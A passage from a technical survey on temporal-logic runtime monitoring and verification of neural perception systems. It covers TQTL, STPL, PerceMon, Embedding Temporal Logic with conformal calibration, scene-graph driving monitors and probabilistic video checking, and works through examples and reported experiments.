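- the quantifiers ∀id@x ("for every object in frame x") and ∃id@x ("for some object in frame x")
- time constraints of the form x ≤ y + n

Suppose that whenever the detector reports a cyclist with confidence above 0.7, it must report the same cyclist with confidence above 0.6 in the next frame. In TQTL, this rule is

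```
□ x. ∀id@x,
  ( C(x, id) = cyclist and P(x, id) > 0.7 )
    → □ y. ( y = x + 1 →
             C(y, id) = cyclist and P(y, id) > 0.6 )
```

At each frame, the formula stores the frame number in x and goes through the frame's objects. For each cyclist detected with confidence, it continues through the stream, storing each frame number in y, and checks the cyclist's identity again when y is x + 1. TQTL has no "next" operator, so the formula finds the next frame by its number. The second confidence threshold is lower, which allows small fluctuations.

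### Cyclist 7 in five frames

Suppose the detector gives cyclist 7 the confidences 0.82 and 0.78 in the first two frames, misses the cyclist in the third, and gives 0.74 and 0.71 in the last two. No other objects are in view.

| Frame | Confidence | Above 0.7? | Above 0.6 in the next frame? | Rule at this frame | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | Yes | Yes (0.78) | True | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.78 | Yes | No (missing) | False | −0.08 |
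| 3 | Missing | No | Irrelevant | True | +∞ |
| 4 | 0.74 | Yes | Yes (0.71) | True | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.71 | Yes | There is no next frame | True | +∞ |

The rule fails at frame 2, so "always" makes it false for the whole recording. At frame 3, where the detector makes its mistake, the rule is true because there is no cyclist in the frame to check.

The last column contains the numbers a TQTL monitor computes in place of "true" and "false". A positive number means that the rule holds. The condition P > 0.7 has the value P − 0.7, or −∞ if the object is missing, and a comparison of classes is worth +∞ or −∞. "Not" changes the sign, "and" takes the smaller value and "or" takes the larger. "If a then b" is therefore max(−a, b), which at frame 2 gives

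max(−(0.78 − 0.7), −∞) = −0.08

"Always" takes the smallest value over all frames, so the quality of the whole recording is −0.08. This number measures how far the detector's confidence in the cyclist exceeded 0.7 in frame 2, not how badly the detector failed in frame 3. It would still be −0.08 if the detector had reported the cyclist in frame 3 with a confidence of 0.5.

Whether the rule holds at frame 5, the last in the recording, depends on how the engineer writes "next". The TQTL formula applies only if frame x + 1 exists, so it is true at the last frame. Hekmatnejad and colleagues define the operator ○ as false there, so with ○ the rule would also fail at frame 5, and it would fail on every recording that ends with a cyclist detected with high confidence. They therefore also use a "weak next", which is true at the last frame. A live monitor can instead wait for frame 6.

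### A cyclist who became a pedestrian

Fainekos and colleagues tested a longer version of the rule, in which the confidence for a cyclist reported above 0.7 must stay above 0.6 for the next five frames. They applied it to the output of SqueezeDet, a small object detector, on a KITTI video that follows a cyclist. KITTI is a collection of traffic recordings from Karlsruhe, Germany.

The rule failed because SqueezeDet reported no cyclist in frames 84 and 85 and instead detected a pedestrian in the same place. Some motion-prediction programs might tolerate such a brief change, so Fainekos and colleagues wrote a more lenient rule. It also accepts a pedestrian with confidence above 0.6 if the centre of the pedestrian's box is less than 40 pixels from the centre of the cyclist's earlier box. The video satisfied that rule.

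Whether the same two frames count as a fault depends on how the rest of the car uses them. The experiment confirms that a monitor can find such an error, but it covers only one video and doesn't measure how often detectors make these errors. The researchers also matched objects between frames by hand, which a tracker would have to do in a car.

### How the monitor reaches a verdict

A monitor can evaluate "always" by working backwards from the last frame:

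□A at frame i = (A at frame i) and (□A at frame i + 1)

For cyclist 7, this gives true at frames 5, 4 and 3, and false at frames 2 and 1. The value at frame 1 is the verdict on the recording. "Until" has a similar equation, so a table with one row for each part of the formula and one column for each frame is enough to evaluate the formula.

The freeze operator adds work, because the inner part of the formula has to be evaluated separately for each value of x. *An Efficient Algorithm for Monitoring Practical TPTL Specifications* (2016) gives a method for TPTL, the logic on which TQTL is based. For T frames, a formula with m parts and v time variables, its running time grows no faster than

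v × m × T²

A one-minute video at 25 frames per second has 1,500 frames, so T² is 2.25 million.

This bound applies only if the time variables are independent, meaning that no part of the formula uses one stored frame number inside the scope of another. The cyclist formula can be written to meet this condition in the later logics. It uses x inside the scope of y, but y is always the number of the current frame, which those logics can refer to directly, so they need only x. A rule that compares an object's confidence in three different frames may need two stored frames at once. Without the condition, monitoring is PSPACE-hard, and no known algorithm is fast for every formula.

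### PerceMon: monitoring while the car drives

PerceMon evaluates rules as frames arrive. Its language, Spatio-temporal Quality Logic, extends TQTL with "next" and with two operators that look back: "previous" and "since". It also treats each box as a set of points, BB(id). Formulas can combine these sets by union, intersection and complement, compare their areas, and measure distances between boxes. An overlap condition, for example, is

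Area(BB(id₁) ∩ BB(id₂)) / Area(BB(id₁)) ≥ 0.3

Because the logic can freeze objects, the two boxes may come from different frames.

PerceMon stores recent frames in a buffer and discards the oldest when the buffer is full. The formula determines the buffer's size. A rule with one "previous" needs one earlier frame, and a rule with one "next" must wait for one later frame. PerceMon does not rule out any delay on principle, but the vehicle keeps moving while the monitor waits. In the tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) stress that a monitor may detect an error too late for full braking to prevent a collision. At 50 kilometres per hour and ten frames per second, a car travels about 1.4 metres between frames. If a rule has to wait for five more frames, the car travels about 7 metres before the monitor gives a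 verdict.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tried two rules that refer only to the current and earlier frames. The first requires that any object detected well inside the picture with confidence above 0.8 was also detected in the previous frame with confidence above 0.7. The rule ignores objects near the edge of the picture so that it doesn't apply to those that have just entered the camera's view.

With thresholds of 0.7 and 0.6, this rule would flag cyclist 7 at frame 4, when the cyclist reappears. If the cyclist never reappeared, the rule would not flag the disappearance. It can also flag a correct detection, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. To catch disappearances, a rule has to require that an object in the previous frame also be in the current one.

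Under the second rule, an object's box must overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30%. The printed formula is weaker. It requires only that the previous frame contain some object such that, if it has the same identity, the boxes overlap by that much. Any object with a different identity meets this condition automatically, so when the previous frame has two objects, the formula is true wherever the boxes are. The quantifier should be "for every object" instead of "for some object".

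The tests took place in CARLA, a driving simulator, with the detector YOLO and the tracker DeepSORT. In one scenario a cyclist crosses a badly lit road after sunset, and in the other a half-hidden pedestrian suddenly steps into the road. Balakrishnan and colleagues added other vehicles to increase the number of objects and measured the time per frame:

| Average number of objects | First rule | Second rule |
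|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.007 ms | 0.007 ms |
| 5 | 0.014 ms | 0.023 ms |
| 10 | 0.54 ms | 0.63 ms |

These times are much shorter than the 100 milliseconds between frames at ten frames per second, but doubling the number of objects from 5 to 10 made the first rule about 39 times slower. Both rules compare pairs of objects, so the number of pairs only quadruples, and the paper does not explain the rest of the increase. It also does not report how many detection errors the two rules found.

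### Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic

Hekmatnejad and colleagues' Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL) can also combine sets of points across many frames. Its "spatial always" operator takes the intersection of an object's boxes over time, and its "spatial eventually" operator takes their union.

Suppose an object covers pixels 0 to 4 along one line of the picture in the first frame, 2 to 6 in the second, and 5 to 9 in the third. The union of the three boxes runs from 0 to 9. Their intersection is empty, although each box overlaps the next. The order of the operators therefore matters, because "in every frame, the box contains a point" is true here, but "some point is in the box in every frame" is false.

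In STPL, the cyclist rule becomes

```
□ ∀id₁. ( C(id₁) = cyclist ∧ P(id₁) > 0.7
    → ○w ∃id₂. ( id₁ = id₂ ∧ C(id₂) = cyclist ∧ P(id₂) > 0.6 ) )
```

where ○w is the weak "next". The variable id₂ ranges over the objects in the next frame, and id₁ = id₂ selects the same cyclist. Writing ∀id₁@x would also store the frame in which the formula chose id₁, so that a later condition could use the cyclist's old box or confidence.

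One of the published requirements checks that a camera records enough frames per second. For three frames after an object first appears, its current box must overlap its original box by at least 10% of the current box's area. In a KITTI example, a cyclist's box runs from 479 to 690 horizontally and from 124 to 382 vertically. In the next frame, it runs from 493 to 699 and from 111 to 383. The overlap measures 197 by 258 pixels and the new box 206 by 272, so the ratio is

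(197 × 258) / (206 × 272) ≈ 0.91

Another requirement is that if the detector is confident about an object far from the picture's edges and the object disappears in the next frame, another object must have covered it. The formula checks whether the two objects' boxes intersect.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues checked KITTI's own labels against this requirement, as if they were a detector's output. They found inconsistent uses of the label "largely occluded" in 17 of the 21 recordings. In one recording of 390 images, the monitor took less than two seconds to flag three frames. In each, a car's label had changed from "partly occluded" to "largely occluded" since the previous frame.

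STPL can also use laser measurements. One requirement is that a car driving towards the vehicle must also have been present in the previous frame. The monitor can flag a violation in two frames from nuScenes, another driving dataset. A car is visible in both camera images, but the annotations include it only in the second because it has no laser points in the first.

### The price of comparing objects

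A rule with several object variables has to consider every combination of objects. With n objects in a frame and k nested variables there are n^k combinations, so 24 objects and three variables give 13,824. For rules without set operations, and with independent time variables, the running time is at most proportional to

n^k × v × m × T²

Set operations add a further factor that depends on how the program stores the sets. If it keeps a list of rectangles, repeated unions and complements can make the list grow exponentially. A quadtree avoids this by dividing the picture into quarters and those into smaller quarters where necessary, down to a fixed resolution.

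Hekmatnejad and colleagues timed the monitor on a laptop processor, using recordings from Berkeley DeepDrive, a collection of driving videos. The recordings had at most 20 to 24 objects in any frame.

| Rule | Object variables | 25 frames | 100 frames | 200 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every object stays inside a given area | 1 | 0.002 s | 0.005 s | 0.008 s |
| Some object moves to the right | 2 | 0.13 s | 2.8 s | 11.3 s |
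| No object's box ever changes | 2 | 1.3 s | 16.3 s | 63.5 s |
| An object that vanishes has another in front of it | 3 | 2.2 s | 16.1 s | 46.9 s |

Checking the second rule took about four times as long on 200 frames as on 100, which matches the T² in the bound. Checking time grows even faster with the number of objects. On 25 artificial frames, checking the rule about vanishing objects took 0.06 seconds with 5 objects and 20 seconds with 40.

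At ten frames per second, 200 frames last 20 seconds, so this program would fall behind a live camera on the last two rules. That delay is acceptable for checking recordings. Hekmatnejad and colleagues consider rules that cover a short, limited time to be practical for use in a moving car.

### What a monitor can find without labels

People usually test a detector by comparing its output with ground truth, which is a set of human labels for what each image shows. A car on the road has no such labels, so it cannot directly observe the errors that Cheng and colleagues list: missed objects, reports of objects that are not there, wrong classes and boxes of the wrong size. Checking whether detections agree over time is one indirect way to find these errors.

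The cyclist rule can do this because it compares the detector's outputs only with each other. *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, a summary of the research project behind STPL, notes that the rule needs no ground truth.

The rule cannot reveal a consistent error, though. It holds if the detector calls the cyclist a pedestrian in every frame. It also holds vacuously if the detector never reports the cyclist.

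Some inconsistencies are not errors, since a cyclist may get off and walk, or disappear behind a lorry. When there is an error, the rule does not identify which frame is wrong. If the detector labels an object a cyclist in one frame and a pedestrian in the next, either label could be the mistake. An engineer has to look at the images, but only at the few the monitor has flagged. Balakrishnan told USC Viterbi, his university's engineering school, that developers could find errors faster this way and use them to train the system further.

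Comparing detectors by their violations is harder. In *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems*, Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues monitored YOLO and SqueezeDet with TQTL and proposed using the results as an alternative quality measure when labels are unavailable. But a detector whose confidence rarely exceeds 0.7 has few chances to violate the cyclist rule. A fair comparison would also need the number of detections the rule applied to and some evidence about the objects each detector missed.

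Other sensors can reveal some consistent errors. A rule could require every three-dimensional box to contain at least one laser point. This would catch an object that a camera detector reports in empty space, even if the detector reports it consistently. The rule would miss an error that both sensors share.

### When the tracker confuses identities

All three logics normally rely on the tracker to keep the same number on each object from frame to frame. If the tracker renumbers cyclist 7 as 12, the rule falsely reports a disappearance. If it gives the number 7 to another cyclist, a real disappearance can go undetected.

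Both mistakes occur between two consecutive KITTI frames that Hekmatnejad and colleagues use as an example. They assigned the identities by hand and note that some objects are not tracked correctly. The boxes suggest the following history for two pedestrian detections:

| Detection | First frame | Second frame |
|---|---|---|
| Near the middle, left edge at pixel 522 | Identity 3 | Missing |
| On the right, left edge at pixel 861, then 877 | Identity 4 | Identity 3 |

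Under the rule that every object must still be present in the next frame, identity 3 passes even though the detector has lost the object that first had that number. The detector still reports the pedestrian on the right, but identity 4 fails. The monitor correctly reports that an object has disappeared, but an engineer relying on its verdict would examine the wrong pedestrian.

A second rule, that an object's consecutive boxes must overlap, can catch this mix-up because the two boxes with identity 3 are hundreds of pixels apart. It would not catch a swap between two cyclists who ride close together.

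Hekmatnejad and colleagues also describe how to match objects without using identities, by having the formula select an object of the same class whose box overlaps the earlier one. In the example, the right-hand pedestrian's boxes overlap by 77 pixels horizontally, so this method would match them correctly. The frame rate must be high enough for an object's box to overlap its earlier one, and the formulas become longer and require more computation to check. Because the class must stay the same, the method cannot match a cyclist whom the detector relabels as a pedestrian.

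### Faster searches and simpler ways to write rules

According to Hekmatnejad and colleagues, Mallick and colleagues proposed using TQTL in 2023 to compare two pedestrian detectors in extreme weather. A disagreement between the detectors can point to an error without labels, unless both make the same error.

Anderson and colleagues introduced spatial regular expressions in 2023 for searching very large collections of recordings, and *Querying Perception Streams with Spatial Regular Expressions* (2024) continues this work. Regular expressions are patterns that programmers use to search text. The spatial version searches for sequences of frames, such as several frames in which the boxes of a car and a pedestrian overlap. The 2023 version cannot quantify over individual objects, which keeps it fast enough for live data. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest using it to find interesting passages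 and then checking only those with STPL.

They also acknowledge that STPL formulas are complex even for experts. PyFoReL, a Python-based language, lets engineers assemble a formula from smaller pieces and ensures that the result is valid STPL. A valid formula can still express the wrong requirement, as the overlap rule in PerceMon illustrates. Hekmatnejad and colleagues propose language models as another way to write formulas, and say engineers would need tools to check the translations.

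Other work aims to make monitors faster. *Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic Using Sequential Networks* (Ulus, 2026) turns formulas of Metric Temporal Logic into networks of simple components for live monitoring. The method is not specific to perception, and the logic has no quantifiers over objects. An engineer could still use it by computing one number from each frame, such as the detector's confidence in the nearest cyclist. But the nearest cyclist may change between frames, so the rule could not require the detector to keep detecting the same one.

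## Temporal properties over other learned outputs

A box detector recognises only the kinds of object in its training data. A specification for a block-stacking robot needs conditions such as "the gripper is holding the block", for which there may be no detector. In 2026, Kapoor and colleagues introduced Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL), which avoids training a detector for every condition. ETL measures how close the current image's embedding is to those of reference images, so an engineer can add a condition by supplying new reference images.

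### Rules about distances

In the earlier example of a robot that has not yet grasped an object, the predicate uses the distance to the nearest reference, so the image only has to resemble one reference. An engineer can choose a different distance function, comparison or way to combine the distances. Formulas join predicates with operators such as "always" and "until". ETL has no quantifiers over objects, so it cannot express a rule about every cyclist in view.

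As in TQTL, a monitor can also compute the margin by which a rule holds or fails. Subtracting the example's four distances from the threshold gives margins of 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and −0.018. "Always not grasped" takes the smallest margin, −0.018, so it is false. "Eventually not grasped" takes the largest, 0.082, so it is true.

The monitor evaluates the formula after each frame, using only the frames received so far. Once an "always" rule fails, it stays false for all later frames. An "eventually" rule is false until the robot reaches its goal, so a false result may only mean that the robot has not reached it yet.

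### Conformal calibration from scratch

Kapoor and colleagues choose the threshold in two ways, and both need recordings with a correct label for every frame. One is to try each observed distance as the threshold and keep the one with the best F1 score. This method balances missed detections against false alarms but guarantees nothing about new recordings.

The other is conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to give a guarantee about a new one:

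1. Collect n labelled recordings that played no part in training.
2. In each recording, find the frames where the condition really holds and note the largest distance among them. This is the recording's score, and any smaller threshold would miss at least one of those frames.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Choose a permitted failure rate α, and use the k-th score as the threshold, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up.

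Suppose nine recordings have these scores:

0.21, 0.24, 0.26, 0.29, 0.30, 0.33, 0.35, 0.38, 0.46

With α = 0.2, k is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the threshold is 0.38. The score of a tenth recording from the same source is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, and in eight of them it is no higher than the threshold. The predicate therefore has at least an 80% chance of detecting every frame of the new recording in which the condition holds.

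A stricter guarantee needs more data. With α = 0.1, the threshold rises to the largest score, 0.46. With α = 0.05, k would be 10, but there are only nine scores. That guarantee requires at least 19 recordings.

The argument assumes that the recordings are exchangeable, meaning every order of the old and new recordings is equally likely. The guarantee no longer applies if engineers calibrate the monitor in a laboratory and then move the robot to a dim kitchen. Neighbouring frames resemble each other too closely to count as separate examples, so it makes sense that each recording contributes only one score.

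The guarantee covers missed detections but not false ones. This suits a rule such as "never come near the obstacle", where a missed detection hides a violation. For "eventually grasp the block", the danger is a false detection, which would make the monitor report success too early. A larger threshold makes this more likely. The guarantee also applies to only one predicate at a time. If a formula has two predicates, each with α = 0.1, the chance that neither misses anything could be as low as 80%.

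### Robots in simulation and in recordings

Kapoor and colleagues first tested ETL on 100 drives by a simulated robot, using 40% of the data for calibration. With the F1 threshold, the predicate for reaching a goal had an F1 score of 0.85, and the one for coming near an obstacle scored 0.80. The monitor also correctly determined whether each test drive satisfied the rule "reach one goal, then another".

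The goal predicate agreed with the true labels on 98.6% of frames. Together with its precision of 0.87 and recall of 0.83, this implies that the robot was at the goal in only about 5% of frames, so even a monitor that always output "no" would have been right about 95% of the time.

Conformal calibration with α = 0.1 raised the goal predicate's recall from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered its precision to 0.79. For the obstacle, where missed detections matter most, recall fell slightly, from 0.94 to 0.92, so the method does not always choose a more cautious threshold than the F1 method. These figures are per frame, but the guarantee is about whole recordings having no missed frames, so they do not test it directly.

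The next experiments used simulated robot arms. Kapoor and colleagues compared ETL with two methods that flag observations unlike those from successful runs. PCA-kmeans measures the distance to the nearest cluster of successful observations, and logpZO estimates how unusual an observation is. The table gives F1 scores:

| Task | ETL, F1 threshold | ETL, conformal threshold | PCA-kmeans | logpZO |
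|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 0.897 | 0.887 | 0.852 | 0.844 |
| Sorting blocks | 0.593 | 0.556 | 0.585 | 0.534 |
| Pick and place | 0.961 | 0.923 | 0.815 | 0.992 |
| Average | 0.817 | 0.789 | 0.751 | 0.790 |

ETL outperforms logpZO with the F1 threshold but not with the conformal one. In pick and place, the monitor was also correct about the order of grasping and placing in all 24 test recordings.

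For data from real robots, Kapoor and colleagues used DROID, a large collection of recorded manipulation tasks. On five tasks with two to four phases each, ETL had an average F1 score of 0.813 and got the order of the phases right in four of the tasks. Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model that answered questions about the frames, scored 0.390 and got the order right in two. The version they used is a small 2024 model with 2 billion parameters, so its results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

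Another DROID test used 15 recordings in which a robot grasps an object and then releases it. The monitor found the right order in all 15, but its "released" predicate had a recall of 1.0, a precision of 0.162 and 16.3% agreement with the true labels. Those numbers fit a predicate that is true in nearly every frame. Such a predicate will almost always be true at some point after a grasp, and the researchers had selected only recordings that contained a release, so the perfect result is not evidence that the monitor can recognise a release. Kapoor and colleagues explain that an open gripper approaching an object looks much like one that has just let go.

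### Driving rules over scene graphs

Traffic law depends on relations that neither a box nor an embedding directly represents, such as which lane a stop sign controls. *Specifying and Monitoring Safe Driving Properties with Scene Graphs* (Toledo, Woodlief et al., 2023) uses a graph whose vertices are entities such as cars, lanes and signs, with attributes such as speed. Its edges are relations such as "is in" and "controls the traffic of".

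A condition becomes true or false by selecting a set of entities and counting them. The definitions in less-lab-uva's *Scene Graph Safety Monitoring (SGSM)*, the published code, include these two:

- hasStop: at least one lane that the car is in is also a lane that a stop sign controls
- isStopped: the car's speed is below a small threshold

The stop-sign rule is then

```
□ ( (¬hasStop ∧ ○hasStop)
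      → ○( hasStop U (isStopped ∨ □hasStop) ) )
```

Suppose a sign controls the car's lane from frame 2 to frame 5. The rule holds if the car stops in frame 4, and fails if the car has not stopped by frame 6, when the sign no longer controls its lane. The last part, □hasStop, covers recordings that end while the car is approaching the sign. One stop can satisfy the formula for two successive signs in the same lane, although the law requires a stop at each.

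A program translates each formula into an automaton, a small machine that moves between states as new graphs arrive. The automaton for this rule has four states, so the monitor does not need to store earlier frames.

Toledo and colleagues took nine properties from Virginia's driving code and tried several time and speed limits for three of them, which gave 15 monitors. They ran three leading driving systems on ten routes each in the CARLA simulator. On average, a system violated 71% of the properties at least once. The systems broke the stop-sign rule in 22 of the 30 runs.

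Some violations result more from how the formula is written than from how the car drives. All 30 runs broke the rule that a car in the rightmost lane must not steer right. The formula counts any steering to the right outside a junction, so a car that follows a right-hand bend breaks it. Toledo and colleagues examined the 17 violations of another rule, which forbids stopping without a reason. In four, the car had stopped behind a vehicle more than 7 metres ahead, which was too far away for the formula to count as a reason. In another four, a traffic light was changing from red.

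The graphs came from the simulator's own data, not from a learned model, so the experiment tested the driving systems and the rules but not how well a monitor works when its graph contains mistakes. If a perception network assigned a sign to the wrong lane, hasStop would be wrong, and the monitor would check the car against the wrong requirement.

The original monitors recorded only the first violation of each property on a route. Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues (2024), in *The SGSM framework*, added a way to reset them and counted almost 1,400 violations in 30 runs, the longest lasting 9.25 minutes.

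### Video scores as probabilities

A monitor can also keep the uncertainty in a detector's score. Choi, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Video Understanding*, search long videos for scenes that match a temporal formula, such as "a school-zone sign and children, until the sign is gone". They convert a detector's score s into a probability:

- 0 if s is below a lower cutoff
- 1 if s is above an upper cutoff
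- 1 / (1 + e^(−k(s − s₀))) in between

They fit k and s₀ so that the result matches how often the detector is right.

Each frame then has one state for every combination of true and false conditions, which makes four states for two conditions. If the probability of a sign is 0.9 and that of children is 0.8, the four states have these probabilities:

| | Children | No children |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0.72 | 0.18 |
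| No sign | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The states of successive frames form a chain, and a probabilistic model checker called STORM computes how likely the chain is to satisfy the formula. Suppose the sign and the children appear together with probability 0.72 in one frame and 0.30 in the next. The probability that they appear together at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.72)(1 − 0.30) = 0.804

This multiplication treats errors in different frames as independent, but a detector that mistakes a post for a child will probably repeat the mistake in the next frame. Small errors also accumulate over many frames. If the detector gives "child" a probability of 0.1 in every frame of a 50-frame video without children, the computed probability of "eventually a child" is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%. The lower cutoff prevents this by setting such low scores to zero.

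Choi and colleagues measured how accurately the system found the right frames in driving videos. For "A until B" in Waymo recordings, the F1 score was 0.83 with the detector Mask R-CNN and 0.20 with the smallest version of YOLOv8. Both tests used the same logic, so the difference came from the detector.

They also gave the detectors' labels to GPT-4 and asked it to find the matching frames. On complex events, temporal logic improved the F1 score by 9–15% over this approach. GPT-4's performance fell sharply on videos longer than about 1,000 seconds, while the temporal logic method performed consistently up to 2,400 seconds. GPT-4 is an old model by 2026 standards, so the gap may have changed. The system examines one frame at a time, which limits its ability to recognise events such as a man falling from a horse.

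*Neuro-Symbolic Evaluation of Text-to-Video Models using Formal Verification* (Sharan, Choi and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar method to generated videos. A language model turns the text prompt into conditions and a formula. A vision-language model outputs "true" or "false" for each condition on three frames at a time, and the probability it assigns to that output becomes the score. After the scores are calibrated, the model checker STORM computes the probability that the video satisfies the formula.

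Sharan and colleagues convert that probability to a rank among the results for many other videos. The final score is the average of four such scores, which cover objects, positions, actions and the whole prompt, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that the video has a 70% chance of matching its prompt.

They wrote 360 prompts and compared the scores with human ratings on 160 of them. The correlation ranged from 0.48 to 0.62 across the four video generators they tested. For prompts with three temporal operators, where the logic should help most, it ranged from −0.01 to 0.78. On real videos, the average score was 0.82 with the right caption and 0.30 with a wrong one. VBench, an established measure of video quality, gave 0.78 and 0.40.

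The results also depended on the vision-language model. When the model was given one frame at a time, the correlations were 0.29 to 0.51 with InternVL2 and −0.02 to 0.16 with Llama 3.2, which was overconfident even after calibration. *We'll Fix it in Post* (2025) uses the satisfaction probability as feedback to improve a generated video.

Both groups call this step formal verification. STORM's calculation is exact for the chain of states, but the chain describes only one video, and any errors in the scores carry over to it.

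### How a classifier divides a continuous world

Verifying a system over all its possible futures requires a model of how its state changes. *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) combines such a model with neural classifiers. The model is a stochastic game, in which the players' choices and chance determine the next state. Each player is a vehicle that uses a classifier to turn the exact state into one of finitely many observations, called percepts.

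The exact state can take infinitely many values, so a program cannot check them one by one. But a ReLU classifier is linear within each on-off pattern of its neurons, so the positions that produce a given percept form a finite number of polytopes (shapes with flat sides).

These regions may need further division, because two positions with the same percept can lead to positions with different percepts. For example, a vehicle might move right along a line from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5, with percepts that change at 1, 2 and 3. From 0.3 it reaches 0.8 and keeps its percept, but from 0.7 it reaches 1.2 and gets a new one. The program therefore has to split the region from 0 to 1 at 0.5. Once every region has width 0.5, each move takes all the positions in one region to the same next region, and no more splits are needed.

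Yan and colleagues solved a game of this kind with two vehicles in a 4 × 4 unit square. One tries to park, and the other tries to crash into it. The final division has 8 × 8 regions for each vehicle, or 4,096 for the pair. The parking vehicle can be heading for either of two spots, which doubles the total to 8,192. All states in a region have the same value, so the program needs to evaluate only one state per region. It repeated this calculation 46 times and took 3,825 seconds.

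Yan and colleagues describe a neural network classifier with ten hidden neurons and show its regions, but the game they solve uses a simpler linear model instead of the neural network. The linear model's boundaries form a regular grid. They also assume that each player's decisions can depend on the full state, including details not included in a percept.

The parking vehicle in the game maximises its expected discounted reward, so the game does not check a temporal formula either. Each step counts 0.6 times as much as the one before. The penalty for crashing is 1,000 points, so delaying a crash by one step reduces the discounted penalty to 600. In part of the square where a crash is unavoidable, the best strategy is therefore to delay it. An immediate crash and a delayed one would both violate the rule "never crash". The reward defines a crash by percepts, as both vehicles appearing in the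 same grid cell before the first has reached its spot.

*Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption of full information for a single agent. The agent knows only its percepts, so it keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states. If a vehicle's belief is uniform over positions 0 to 4 and its classifier outputs the percept for positions 1 to 2, the new belief is uniform over 1 to 2. The calculation uses the classifier's actual boundaries, so it accounts for the classifier's mistakes.

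This model is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Yan and colleagues computed lower and upper bounds on the best expected reward and tested the method on car parking and aircraft collision avoidance, both with trained ReLU networks. The method gave tighter lower bounds than SARSOP, a solver for models with finitely many states, but took longer because operations on polytopes require a lot of computation. Yan and colleagues also kept the discount here, noting that without one the problem is undecidable even for finite models, so no algorithm can solve every case.

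*Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) adds a fully informed opponent and studies two cases, one in which a vehicle meets a pedestrian and one in which a pursuer chases an evader. *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2024) develops strategies for the same kind of game.

### One recording, new recordings or every future

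The approaches produce different kinds of guarantee:

| Approach | Result | What the result covers | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene-graph monitor | True or false | One drive | A correct graph |
| ETL with conformal calibration | A limit on how often a predicate misses something | New recordings of the same kind | Exchangeable recordings and correct labels |
| Model checking of video scores | A probability | One video | Accurate probabilities and independent errors |
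| Games and POMDPs | An expected reward, computed approximately or within bounds | Every future that the model allows | An accurate model of motion and perception |

A guarantee that covers more cases can be weaker for any single case. An expected reward is an average, so a strategy with a high expected reward may still lead to a crash in some futures. A 90% conformal guarantee permits missed detections in one recording out of ten, and it doesn't give the probability that a particular verdict is correct. The scene-graph monitor covers only one drive, but its verdict on that drive is correct if its graphs are.

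The games cover every future because their designers can write down how each action changes the state. In the parking example, each move is exactly 0.5 units long. If a real vehicle sometimes moved 0.6 units, it could reach regions that the calculation had ruled out, and the computed value would no longer apply to it.
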